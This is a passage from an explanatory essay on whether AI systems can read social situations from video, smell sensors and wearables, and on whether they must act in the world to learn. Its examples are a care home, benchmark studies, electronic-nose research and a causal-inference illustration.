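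The model was slightly better than people at identifying what one person was attending to, but far worse at detecting whether two people shared attention. No other general-purpose model scored above 62.0% on shared attention. Gazelle, a specialised gaze-tracking network about a ninetieth the size of Qwen3.5-27B, scored 64.7%, which was still far below people.

Qin and Isik found a similar pattern in the older vision models, which also lacked information about how people were positioned relative to each other. The pattern also fits De Jaegher and Di Paolo's view that some of what matters socially exists only between people. For example, a mother and child looking at the same cup are doing something together that can't be seen from either one's gaze alone. But detecting shared attention doesn't obviously require a body, and these models may simply have had little training on it.

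The last row of the table suggests that models guess. Huynh and colleagues think models do worse on consequences than on causes because an action can have many possible consequences. If a mother offers a toy, for example, the child may do any number of things. But the clip shows what the child did, and people who watched it answered 94% of the questions correctly. Models were also less accurate on short events. When asked what happened at a given moment, they were typically right about 44% of the time for actions lasting under a second and 60% for those lasting five seconds or more. Many of the cues a care worker uses, such as a glance at a photograph, last less than a second.

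The only OpenAI and Google models that the researchers tested were smaller ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The companies' larger models might do better. Even GPT-5 mini, when asked to describe an interaction freely, mentioned 43.8% of the details that people had recorded, twice as many as any other model.

### When to say something

The most recent of these tests, *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), covers 17 models, some newer and stronger than those in the earlier tests. It tested eight abilities with 1,000 questions about 630 video episodes. One ability is timing, or deciding whether to respond now, wait, keep listening or stay out of it. The care worker made this kind of decision when she put down the tray and promised to come back in ten minutes.

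Models had to explain their answers, and the researchers calculated a "verified" score for each question:

v = a × c × e × l / 1.44

Here a is the credit for the answer, c is 1 if the model gave an informative reason and 0 otherwise, e is a grade for how well cues in the video support the reason, and l is a grade for the reason's logic. The maximum for both e and l is 1.2. A correct answer with an adequate but unremarkable reason gets 1 / 1.44, or 69% of full credit. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, graded the reasons, and psychologists who checked a sample agreed with 90% of its decisions.

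Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from July 2026, did best overall. Five people answered 300 randomly chosen questions from the set, but their reasons were not graded.

| Ability | Gemini 3.6 Flash, verified | Gemini 3.6 Flash, answer only | People, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing who does and says what | 91.8% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| Interpreting someone's state of mind | 79.7% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
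| Working out what support they want | 70.0% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Deciding when to respond | 47.8% | 66.7% | 79.4% |
| Choosing what to say | 79.3% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| Choosing a gesture or action | 89.6% | 93.6% | 85.1% |
| Using what happened before | 90.9% | 96.7% | 82.5% |
| Respecting risks and refusals | 91.2% | 93.2% | 89.2% |

Judged on answers alone, the model averaged 85.7% across the eight abilities and people averaged 84.8%. That is striking next to the scores on mime and egocentric video, but the tests differ, so it's unclear how much of the difference is progress. The exception is timing, where all 17 models had their lowest verified scores. On answers alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 54.2% on timing and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.6%.

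In the fair comparison on timing, the model scored 66.7% and people scored 79.4%, but this rests on only 72 questions for the model and 35 for people. The drop from 92% for cues to 48% for timing overstates the problem, because the low verified score for timing mostly reflects weak explanations. Across all the models, graders found the reason weakly supported or contradicted in half of the correct timing answers, compared with 8% of correct answers to other multiple-choice questions.

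The models' weak reasons could mean that they were guessing, but knowing when to speak may well be tacit knowledge. A care worker who gets it right might also struggle to name the cue they relied on. Hu and colleagues didn't grade people's reasons, so nobody knows how much doing so would have lowered people's scores.

Two other results still suggest that the difficulty with timing is real. On 21 of the 72 questions, at least five of the eight leading commercial models chose the same wrong answer, so their mistakes about when to step in follow a common pattern. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 3,657 similar examples, its overall score rose from 48% to 73%, but its timing score fell from 40% to 32%. Further training raised the timing score only to 35%.

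### How much comes from the question alone

A model can score well on a video test without relying on the video. Researchers can measure how much one kind of input contributed by repeating the test without it, which is called an input control. Hu and colleagues ran this control on two smaller open models.

| Input | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniCPM-V4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and any answer options only | 64.0% | 57.2% |
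| With a transcript | 67.0% | 60.1% |
| With images | 73.4% | 65.7% |
| With images and transcript | 76.5% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B scored 64.0% without any information about what happened. Some of the wrong options may have been easy to rule out, and the model may also have used general social knowledge, for example that it is usually better to let someone finish speaking. The test doesn't separate these two explanations. Using social knowledge would be a real ability, and one that people who think text is enough would expect, but it isn't reading a situation. Adding the video and transcript together raised the score by 12.5 percentage points, about a third of the gap to 100%.

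Images helped about three times as much as the transcript. They helped most on questions about who did what, where removing them lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 31 points. Replacing the video with a single still from the middle lowered the overall score by only 4.3 points, so much of the benefit did not depend on movement.

The gains from images (9.4 points) and from the transcript (3.0) add up almost exactly to the gain from having both. That is little sign of synergy as the information measure defines it, although accuracy is only a rough stand-in for bits. But a transcript leaves out tone of voice, so this comparison could not have shown the kind of synergy in the sharp-tongued man's remarks.

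The other tests give quite different estimates of what video adds:

| Test | Model | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoNormia | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | 53.7% |
| MimeQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.5% | 38.3% |
| PsycheMME | Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0% | 76.5% |

The researchers tested different models and also chose their questions in different ways. Rezaei and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer without the video, which guaranteed a low score in the first column. Li and colleagues chose performances in which almost everything is visual. The NEST annotators worked with the sound off, which helps explain why adding a transcript raised scores by only about 1%. These figures don't measure how often sight or sound would change the right decision in everyday life, because nobody drew the questions at random from everyday situations.

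PsycheMME also tests whether knowing a person's history helps a model. On 40 questions that depended on earlier events or a person's known preferences, Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.5% without the person's history and 82.5% with it. Someone else's history barely helped (45.0%). Part of the 40-point gain is built in, because the researchers wrote these questions to depend on the past. But it is larger than the 31 points that images added on questions about who did what, where images helped most.

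## What smell and body-worn sensors could add

Tests based on film and video leave out smell, pulse and touch. In the care home, the only clue to an infection was a faint smell of urine, which neither a camera nor a microphone would have detected. Smell is also a hard test of the view that text is enough, because many languages have few words for it.

### Few words for smells

English speakers can call a tomato or a bus "red", but they mostly have to describe an odour by naming a source, such as lemon or smoke. Ozguroglu, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *New York Smells* that there are fewer words for smells than for the other senses. This makes it hard even to choose the labels for training a machine.

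The shortage of words for smells isn't universal. *Odors are expressible in language, as long as you speak the right language* (Majid and Burenhult, 2014) reports that speakers of Jahai, a language of the Malay Peninsula, named odours about as easily as colours, while English speakers found odours much harder. But models learn mostly from languages like English.

Language models know a lot about smell from text. GPT-4's ratings of how strongly words evoke smell agreed with people's ratings as closely as people agreed with each other, and *AromaGen* (2026) uses the knowledge already in multimodal models to turn a written description into a recipe for an aroma. Identifying a real smell from someone's description is harder. *Smell with Genji* (2026) mentions an experiment in which people sniffed a scent and described it to a language model, which tried to identify it. The model had limited success,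 which varied from scent to scent. It had only the description to work from, so it missed whatever the person couldn't put into words.

### What people can smell about each other

In a typical experiment on body odour, donors avoid perfume and strongly flavoured food, wash with unscented soap, and wear cotton pads under their arms or sleep in a clean T-shirt. Other people then sniff the cotton, usually without knowing where it came from.

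Fear is the best-studied case. In *Fear-related chemosignals modulate recognition of fear in ambiguous facial expressions*, Zhou and Chen (2009) collected sweat from men watching frightening films. Women who smelled it were more likely to see fear in an ambiguous facial expression, but the sweat made no difference when the expression was clear. In *Human Fear Chemosignaling*, De Groot and Smeets (2017) combined the research on fear sweat and found an average effect of about 0.36 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen response to fear sweat would exceed a randomly chosen response to ordinary sweat about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

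Illness can also change how people smell. For *The Scent of Disease* (2014), Olsson, Lundström and colleagues injected healthy volunteers with a bacterial toxin that activates the immune system. Within hours, other people found the volunteers' body odour more unpleasant than after a placebo. Joy Milne, a retired Scottish nurse, noticed a change in her husband's smell years before doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease. She connected the smell with the disease only when she met other patients who smelled the same. Researchers later gave her T-shirts worn by six patients and six people without a diagnosis. Her only apparent mistake was attributing the disease to one of the undiagnosed people, who received the diagnosis months later.

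Close relatives can recognise each other by smell too. In *Mothers' recognition of their newborns by olfactory cues* (1987), Kaitz, Good and colleagues found that most mothers could pick out their own baby's garment by smell after less than an hour with the baby.

*There is chemistry in social chemistry* (Ravreby, Snitz and Sobel, 2022) used an electronic nose to compare the smell of same-sex friends who said they had "clicked" as soon as they met. The friends smelled more alike than random pairs did. Friends might smell alike because they eat and live alike, so the researchers also sampled strangers before they met and then had them play a wordless game of mirroring each other's movements. Similarity in smell predicted with 71% accuracy which pairs would click. The samples were small, and other laboratories need to repeat the result.

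Some well-known findings about body odour have not held up when other researchers tried to repeat them. Gelstein, Yeshurun and colleagues (2011) reported in *Human Tears Contain a Chemosignal* that sniffing women's tears made women's faces less sexually attractive to men. Gračanin, van Assen and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce this in *Chemosignalling effects of human tears revisited*. The laboratory behind the original study has since reported a different effect, that women's tears make men less aggressive in a computer game.

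Fear sweat is therefore a weak signal even after researchers have removed the smells of soap, cooking and laundry. The care worker relied on a smell that is much easier to recognise. Anyone can recognise urine, alcohol, burnt toast, or the perfume a resident wears only when her son is coming. These smells have social meaning because of what people know about the situation, and a machine could use them without detecting any hidden chemical signal between people.

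### How an electronic nose works

Each kind of odour molecule binds to several kinds of receptor in the human nose, and the brain recognises a smell such as coffee from the combination. An electronic nose works on the same principle. The Cyranose 320, a handheld device that Ozguroglu and colleagues used, draws air over 32 sensors made of a polymer that conducts electricity. The polymer swells as it absorbs molecules from the air, which changes its electrical resistance. Each sensor responds to many chemicals, so the pattern across all 32 is used to identify an odour.

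The air around an object has its own smell, so the device takes two kinds of reading. For ten seconds it draws in background air through an inlet on its side, to get a baseline. Then it samples the air close to the object through its snout. A traditional summary of the result, the smellprint, gives each sensor one number:

S = (R_max − R₀) / R₀

R₀ is the sensor's average resistance in the background air and R_max is its peak resistance near the object. If one sensor's resistance rises from 200 to 210 units and another's from 150 to 153, their numbers are 0.05 and 0.02. The smellprint leaves out how fast each sensor reacted and how the sensors' readings changed together.

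Subtracting the background air can also remove a smell that a care home would want to know about. If the whole room smells of urine, so does the background air, and a smellprint of the blanket might show very little. A care worker notices the smell because she has just come in from the corridor, but a device that stays in the room would have to compare this morning's air with its record of other mornings.

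Long records are hard to make with these sensors, however, because their response to the same substance drifts over months and varies with temperature and humidity. Ozguroglu and colleagues add that what a model learns from one type of sensor does not easily transfer to another, so a new device may need new training data. *Can Sensors Really Learn to Smell?* (Dam, 2026) describes a review that lists better sensor stability among the requirements for making digital smelling useful in fields such as healthcare.

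### A nose in New York

Most earlier odour datasets came from laboratories. Ozguroglu and colleagues mounted cameras on their electronic nose and took it to parks, streets, libraries, offices, flats and dining halls in New York. In 60 sessions over two months, they recorded 7,000 pairs of smells and images from 3,500 objects.

Because few words were available to label smells, the researchers used contrastive learning to train a model to match each smell with the photograph taken with it. In tests, they gave the model a smell it had not been trained on and had it rank 933 photographs by how well they matched. The right photograph had a median rank of 28, compared with 467 by chance. It was among the first ten for about 30% of smells, compared with 1% by chance. A model trained on smellprints instead of the full sensor readings had a median rank of 329, so smellprints leave out much of the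 useful information.

The researchers also tested whether simple classifiers could name the object, its material and the type of place from smell alone. These are the results for one of their network designs:

| | Guessing | Network with random weights | Trained on photographs | Trained directly on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (49 categories) | 2.0% | 8.7% | 19.8% | 17.9% |
| Material | 1.9% | 9.4% | 12.3% | 11.9% |
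| Type of place (8 categories) | 12.5% | 74.5% | 95.0% | 99.5% |

An accuracy of 20% for objects is low, but ten times better than guessing. Some of the apparent errors may come from incorrect labels. GPT-4o labelled the objects and materials from the photographs, and when the researchers checked 50 of the material labels, they agreed with 84%. GPT-4o often labelled a window as whatever was behind it.

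The near-perfect score for places is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers divided the objects at random between training and testing, so smells from the same session ended up in both. All the smells recorded in a library one afternoon share the same background air, temperature and humidity. A model can match a test smell to that afternoon's recordings and label it "library" without having learned anything about how libraries smell. Ozguroglu and colleagues say the score mainly measures this kind of matching. The network with random weights had learned nothing about smell before the classifier was added and still got 74.5%, which supports their reading.

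The same problem may affect the matching of smells to photographs. If the 933 test photographs were spread evenly over 60 sessions, there would be about 16 from each. A model that always identified the right session, then guessed among its photographs, would rank the right one about eighth on average. A model could therefore achieve a median rank of 28 without recognising any objects. The model's choices suggest that it did recognise some, since the smell of a book brought up pictures of other books, but it could have been recognising libraries, where books tend to be.

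A smaller experiment avoids the difficulty. The researchers alternated between two species of grass on one lawn, trained a classifier on some sessions and tested it on a new one. It identified 39 of 42 samples correctly (92.9%). Because the place was always the same, the model must have detected a difference between the grasses. A system for care homes would need an equivalent test in a building left out of its training data, since success in the rooms it was trained on would be weak evidence that it works in another home.

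### Peanuts, garlic and pictures from the web

*New York Smells* used a professional instrument, while *SmellNet* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used small, cheap gas sensors with six channels. The researchers recorded 50 foods (nuts, spices, herbs, fruits and vegetables) for ten minutes on each of six days, and cleared the air between recordings. Including 43 mixtures, the collection totals 68 hours.

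Their best model named the right food 63.3% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Its training also used chemical analyses from laboratory machines too bulky to carry around. Fruits formed fairly distinct groups in the sensor readings, while nuts and vegetables overlapped. These were single foods in a controlled space, and the foods on a breakfast tray in a bedroom would be harder to identify. *Smell with Genji* reports that accuracy on a large dataset of everyday substances fell markedly when the system was tested on live samples instead of recordings.

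Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *See & Sniff*, added photographs to the SmellNet smell recordings without collecting any new smells. They paired each 50-second stretch of a food's smell with a random web photograph of that food, and trained a model to link the two. The model recognised foods from smell alone 57.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% for a version trained without photographs. Both versions did better with stretches twice as long, and the gap remained.

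The model could also find the source of a smell in a picture. It was tested on 100 photographs that each contained two foods. Given each food's smell in turn, it had to mark the matching food. It marked both correctly in 35% of the photographs. A program given the foods' names instead succeeded in 41%, so the smell was almost as useful as a name.

### Osmo's ten million labels

Osmo, a New York company that grew out of research at Google, uses a more expensive method, paying people to describe smells. In 2023 it and the Monell Center, a research institute in Philadelphia, presented a model trained on the structures and smells of 5,000 molecules. According to Monell Center's *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell*, 15 trained panellists each described 400 odorants using 55 words, from "mint" to "musty", and the model's descriptions were better than the panellists'. However, the researchers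 measured both against the panel's average, which favours a model, as it did with everyday norms. The model also needed each molecule's identity as input, and nobody knows exactly which molecules are in a resident's bedroom.

The company's newer system learns from mixtures. Le Fil IA's *Une start-up de l'olfaction affirme que son nez artificiel à base d'IA* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that about 70 trained evaluators have helped produce more than ten million human labels. By comparison, public databases contained fewer than 200,000 descriptions of smells. The chemical data come from instruments that run continuously, and consist of 800 million "tokens" describing molecules and their concentrations.

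Osmo's founder, Alex Wiltschko, says the company's system now detects and distinguishes odours as well as an average person, and creates them about as well as a junior perfumer. When asked for a Portuguese custard tart scent aimed at men aged 18 to 23, the system produced three formulas within minutes. The company has also used its technology to detect counterfeit trainers from the chemistry of their materials.

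If software can distinguish smells about as well as an average person, the lack of words for smells is not a lasting obstacle. Osmo overcame it by hiring people to sniff and describe smells, much as asking people for the missing details produced better captions. But Osmo's labels describe what something smells like ("hazelnut", "peach", "marine"), while the care worker needed to know what a smell meant. For example, Wiltschko says the smell of a newborn baby shares many tokens with that of a plate of cooked spaghetti. The chemistry may be close, but a parent would react to the two smells differently.

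### Smells that don't match the picture

*See & Sniff* could use web photographs because an apple smells much the same whether it is large, small, on a table or on a tree. In a care home, smell is most useful when it changes without any visible sign, as when a resident's room looks the same on two mornings but smells of urine on only one.

Contrastive learning on paired smells and photographs mainly captures what the two share, so nothing in the training encourages the smell encoder to keep a hint of infection that is present only in the smell. The encoder might keep that hint anyway, since the grass experiment suggests that training on photographs preserves some fine detail.

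Tsonis, Wang and Kalogeiton (2026), in *What Images Cannot Say*, try to fill part of this gap with language. Because a photograph shows only part of a scene but smells come from all around, they had a model describe the object and surroundings in each of the New York photographs, along with the smells one would expect there, such as vehicle exhaust on a busy street. Training the nose on these descriptions as well as the photographs made it better at matching smells to images. They know of no earlier work that combined a smell sensor with both pictures and text.

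The descriptions are still guesses from what the camera could see, so an electronic nose trained on them learns that a street probably smells of exhaust. For a bedroom with clean sheets and a breakfast tray, the training text would mention "toast" and "coffee" but leave out a worrying smell with no visible source.

People could supply better labels, but no published dataset seems to link sensor readings of odours to social situations. The earlier collections that Feng and colleagues list cover single molecules, mixtures, pure gases, coffee and beef. *New York Smells* covers benches, books and leaves, and a university ethics board decided that collecting it was not research on human subjects. Feng and colleagues mention sensing emotional states and stress only as an ambition. The study of friends, which used the T-shirts of a few dozen people, comes closest to such a dataset.

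Such a dataset could be simple. Staff in a few care homes could note what they smelled, what they thought it meant and what they did, while an electronic nose recorded the air. Researchers could then measure how much the recordings improve a model's predictions of the staff's decisions. Until somebody does this, we can only guess how much a sense of smell would help a machine understand social life, even if the sensors keep improving.

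### Pulse, movement and who is talking

Watches and phones have collected far more data than electronic noses. A typical watch measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and records movement with a motion sensor. Some devices also measure the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweating.

These signals show how aroused a body is more clearly than they show why. In *Introducing WESAD* (2018), Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues put sensors on the chests and wrists of 15 people, who gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel. At other times they read quietly or watched funny videos. Programs distinguished stress from the other states with up to 93% accuracy, but with at best 80% accuracy when separating stress, amusement and a neutral state. Stress is harder to detect in daily life, where climbing stairs also raises the pulse.

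In *Emotion Recognition using Wireless Signals*, Zhao, Adib and Katabi (2016) measured heartbeat and breathing by bouncing radio waves off people who were recalling happy, sad, angry or pleasant experiences. Their device identified the emotion 87% of the time after training on the same person, but only 72% of the time for someone new. The care worker had a similar advantage after eight months with the resident, because a flat voice or a slow morning is meaningful only in comparison with how that person usually is.

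The K-EmoCon dataset comes closer to ordinary social life. Park, Cha and colleagues (2020) had 32 people debate in pairs while wearing sensors. For every five seconds of the recording, the debater, the partner and outside observers each rated how the debater felt. Most video tests have only onlookers' ratings. With all three, researchers can check whether a debater's pulse reveals something the partner missed. Sixteen debates are too few to settle this, and a debate between volunteers differs from a silence between a resident and her carer.

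Speech can be informative even if nobody records the words. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, used badges that logged who was speaking and when. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking performed worse on a range of tasks. Like the shared attention that video models were bad at detecting, turn-taking is a property of the group and not of any one member, but badges can measure it with a clock and a microphone.

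Several groups now connect such data to language models. One of the largest efforts is *SensorLM*, by Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) at Google, which learned from nearly 60 million hours of recordings from over 103,000 people's watches and fitness trackers. There was too much data for people to describe by hand, so a program generated descriptions that give averages, describe trends and peaks, and name activities such as sleeping or running. The model can recognise activities it has no specific training for, and describe a day's readings in words.

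The descriptions limit what a model can learn about social life, as captions do for images. They may include the fact that the resident's pulse jumped at ten past seven, but if the reason was a phone call from her son, neither the signal nor the program that describes it contains that information. To learn the reason, the model would need a second source, such as a microphone, a call log or a care worker's note.

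A watch would probably help most with the resident at the window because it could show that she hardly slept and has been sitting still since six, and that both are unusual for her. The care worker had to infer the bad night from a smell. After eight months of wear, the watch would also have a record of the resident's ordinary nights, though it wouldn't contain the date of her husband's death.

### Who has agreed to this

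A person can take off a watch, but a microphone, radio sensor or electronic nose in a room also picks up visitors, other residents and staff. Smell is hard to keep private because people can't easily control what they give off and may not know what it reveals. Ozguroglu and colleagues warn that machine olfaction could reduce privacy by revealing people's health. An electronic nose sensitive enough to detect a resident's infection might also detect that a visitor has been drinking. Some residents with dementia can't give meaningful consent, though they may be among those such a device would help most.

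EU data protection law gives health data special protection and usually requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process it. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned the sale and use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The lawmakers' reasons include scientific doubts about reading emotions from people's expressions.

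The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice, a pulse or a way of typing. Body odour would probably count too. The ban doesn't cover working out someone's mood from the content of a written message, or detecting pain or fatigue, which the Act treats as physical states rather than emotions. This rule therefore allows a watch that warns a night nurse she is too tired to drive home, but not one that tells her manager she is unhappy. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the medical exception is strict and does not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout at work.

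Under the same guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers'. By the same reasoning, a care home could probably use a device to recognise a resident's distress if it followed the Act's other rules for emotion recognition, which include telling the people exposed to it. But care workers do their jobs in residents' rooms, so a microphone there would pick up both voices. The device would have to tell them apart and avoid inferring the care worker's emotions.

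## Whether watching is enough without acting and being answered

A microphone and a watch could record a resident for eight months without speaking to her. Software trained on those recordings would learn what usually happens on her bad mornings, but not what would have happened if someone had spoken sooner or stayed longer. How far non-robotic software can get depends largely on how much this gap matters. The gap's importance also depends on the separate roles of moving a body and getting answers from other people, which are often treated as one thing.

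### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day when they put them in pairs on a small carousel in the light. One kitten walked, which carried the other around. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten's view changed in response to its own steps. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked kept to the shallow side, while the carried kittens showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

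In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and colleagues had each kitten use one eye while walking and the other while riding. Each kitten later passed the test with the first eye and failed with the second, so a general fear of moving can't explain the result. Boredom might explain it, since a kitten that loses interest while riding would learn less through the eye it uses then. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues showed toy cars racing on a track to kittens that couldn't walk around, and with something interesting to watch, these kittens did learn to see the drop.

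Held ran similar experiments on people, who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They learned to correct for the shift by walking, but not by sitting in a wheelchair that someone else pushed, or even by driving the wheelchair themselves. Other laboratories had mixed success in repeating results of this kind, and some found that people adapted without moving at all. If Held was right, acting mainly teaches the skill it exercises. A robot that practised carrying trays would then learn little about when to speak, and would need practice at speaking.

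The kitten experiment is weaker evidence about machines than one might expect. It tested whether an animal could guide its own paws by sight, which a smart speaker never has to do. Also, a bored kitten stops paying attention, whereas a neural network in training processes every frame its developers feed it.

### One child's head camera

A camera on a toddler's head is like the carried kitten, because the child decides where the camera goes. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from one child aged 6 to 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking hours. The network learned contrastively, by matching 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed remarks from the same moments. It then had to pick which of four pictures matched a word, such as "ball".

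| | 22 things from the child's own video | 64 kinds of object on a white background |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Trained with the remarks shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

Watching and listening were therefore enough to connect many words with things, though the network had trouble recognising unfamiliar examples. It also failed to learn "hand". The adults mostly used the word while the child was playing with sand, so the network linked it with sand. An adult would soon correct a child who made this mistake aloud, but nobody could correct the network. Vong and colleagues also estimate that one directly labelled picture is worth at least seven examples from natural speech.

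Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, later repeated the basic result with about 500 hours of video from three children, although the networks learned differently from each child's data. The original network went over its recordings many times, which no child can do, but the one in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) learned words from a single pass through the recordings in chronological order. *Objects Before Words* (2026) reports a gain of 2.6 percentage points from tracking objects across frames before linking them to words.

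*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Its best model scored 81.6% on a similar four-picture test with 60 objects, but that model's vision network had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. Models that learned to see only from the children's video did far worse, no matter how much of it they were given.

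Most of what people say around a child doesn't name anything in view. Frank and colleagues estimate that only about 16% of remarks refer to something visible in the frame paired with them. When they trained the best model only on pairs that a program had judged to match, its score rose to 88.8%. Training it only on the other pairs reduced its accuracy sharply.

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) measured the same weakness on a scale where 0 means that words and pictures match no better than at random. Ordinary captioned images scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and children's head-camera video 0.01. Models trained only on the head-camera video scored close to chance on tests of nouns, adjectives and grammar.

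This is a problem for a device in a care home that only listens, because staff rarely say aloud what a resident's posture means. The useful moments in the children's recordings also came partly from interaction, as Vong and colleagues acknowledge. The child picked things up and looked at them, and adults responded. A camera on a shelf would record fewer such moments.

By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than any of Frank and colleagues' models, yet they recognise few of the test words. They then learn very fast during their second year, while the models improve much more gradually. Better memory, attention and vision might explain the acceleration, as might a growing ability to work out what other people mean. Frank and colleagues call these explanations speculation, and they can't tell from their data which are right.

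### A million hours of video

Software can also learn from recordings how events unfold. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. (Garcia and Isik used a later version in their work on social scenes.) An encoder E turns video into vectors, and a predictor P fills in the vectors for parts that the researchers have hidden. Training minimises

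| P(E(visible parts)) − E(hidden parts) |

The model doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact position of each blade of grass. It became good at recognising movements. Its five best guesses about what someone in a kitchen would do next included the right action about 40% of the time, which was then a record.

Assran and colleagues say, however, that the model's predictions at this stage "do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions". They therefore trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of how the arm had moved. This predictor can plan, by searching for the actions a that bring the predicted result closest to a picture of the goal:

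minimise | P(a, current state) − E(goal) |

Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up objects and put them elsewhere, although neither laboratory had supplied any training data.

The model learned from over 16,000 times as much ordinary video as robot video. Even the second stage was a form of watching, because the model learned from recordings of the arm while people steered it by remote control. It needed a record of what somebody did and what followed to learn what actions do, but it didn't have to act itself.

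Much less video is enough for some kinds of prediction. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 868 hours of video from children's head cameras. It scored close to 100% on most parts of a test about what happens when a hand moves objects, and a version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. However, the test covers only very short stretches of time, and the model is given the hand's final position.

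Video models do much worse when a small detail decides the outcome. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, gave 11 of them 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box on a table is just past the point where it would fall off in one picture and just short of it in the other. The models had to produce a video of what happens next from each picture and got credit only if both videos in a pair were right, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, scored 18.3%.

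A model can do worse than guessing here because producing the same outcome for both pictures always fails. The scoring was also strict, since an unclear video counted as wrong. But when the researchers told the models the right outcome, the best score rose to 73.7%, so the models could often show the right outcome in a video even when they couldn't work it out themselves.

This result counts against learning by generating video, but it doesn't show that a model has to act. Luo and colleagues also tested a Gemini model that, like the video generators, had no body. It looked at the pictures and answered in words, and it changed its answer for 61% of the small shifts that changed the outcome but only 15% of the equally small shifts that didn't.

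### When recordings mislead

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, argues that more clips alone will leave physical causes and the effects of actions uncertain. Recordings show which events occur together, but it takes intervention to learn which events cause others. Recordings of social life are especially likely to mislead about causes, because people act for reasons that a camera may miss.

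Suppose a device records a resident on 100 mornings when she is sad. She wants company on half of them and to be alone on the other half. Her care worker can usually tell which.

| | She wants company | She wants to be alone |
|---|---|---|
| Care worker stays | 40 mornings, cheers up on 32 | 10 mornings, cheers up on 1 |
| Care worker leaves | 10 mornings, cheers up on 5 | 40 mornings, cheers up on 24 |

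The resident cheers up on 33 of the 50 mornings when the care worker stays (66%) and on 29 of the 50 when she leaves (58%). Software that couldn't tell the two kinds of morning apart would conclude that staying is better. But if somebody stayed every time, the resident would cheer up on only 45 of the 100 mornings, compared with 55 if everybody left. In the notation of causal inference,

P(cheers up | stays) = 0.66, but P(cheers up | do(stays)) = 0.45

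where "do" means that someone stays whatever kind of morning it is. Staying looks good in the recordings because the care worker mostly stayed when the resident wanted her to.

A better sensor could solve this without the software having to act. If it picked up whatever the care worker used to recognize each kind of morning, the software could compare mornings of the same kind. It would learn to stay on one kind and leave on the other, and the resident would cheer up on 70 mornings, more than the care worker's 62.

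If the care worker relied on something that no sensor recorded, recording more mornings with the same sensors wouldn't help. The software would have to vary what it does and observe the results, or ask a question such as "Would you like some company?" Asking is also an intervention, and a device can do it without hands.

### Language models in charge of a robot

A robot can also intervene physically, but many tests of language models in robots use a model that was already trained without the robot's body. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on delivering butter to someone in an office. The models made the decisions but did not have to control fine movements.

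Two of the steps were social. The robot had to notice that the person was no longer where it expected and ask where they had gone. After delivering the butter, it had to wait for them to confirm they had taken it. Overall, the best models scored 40% and people averaged 95%. The models struggled most with planning routes in several stages and social understanding, and models with extra training for robot tasks did no better.

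These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well score higher. But neither social step requires dexterity, and a voice assistant that arranged deliveries could make the same mistakes. Operating a robot didn't give the models the tact they lacked. *Learning* through a body might still help, but Butter-Bench did not test that.

Robots' physical skill has since advanced quickly. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. These results weaken any claim that language models can't control a body, but they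 measure physical skill, not social understanding.

Research on how people get on with such robots is at an early stage. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and found the work largely exploratory, with widely differing set-ups and measures. The review excluded chatbots, so it can't show what a robot adds beyond what a chatbot offers.

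### Getting an answer

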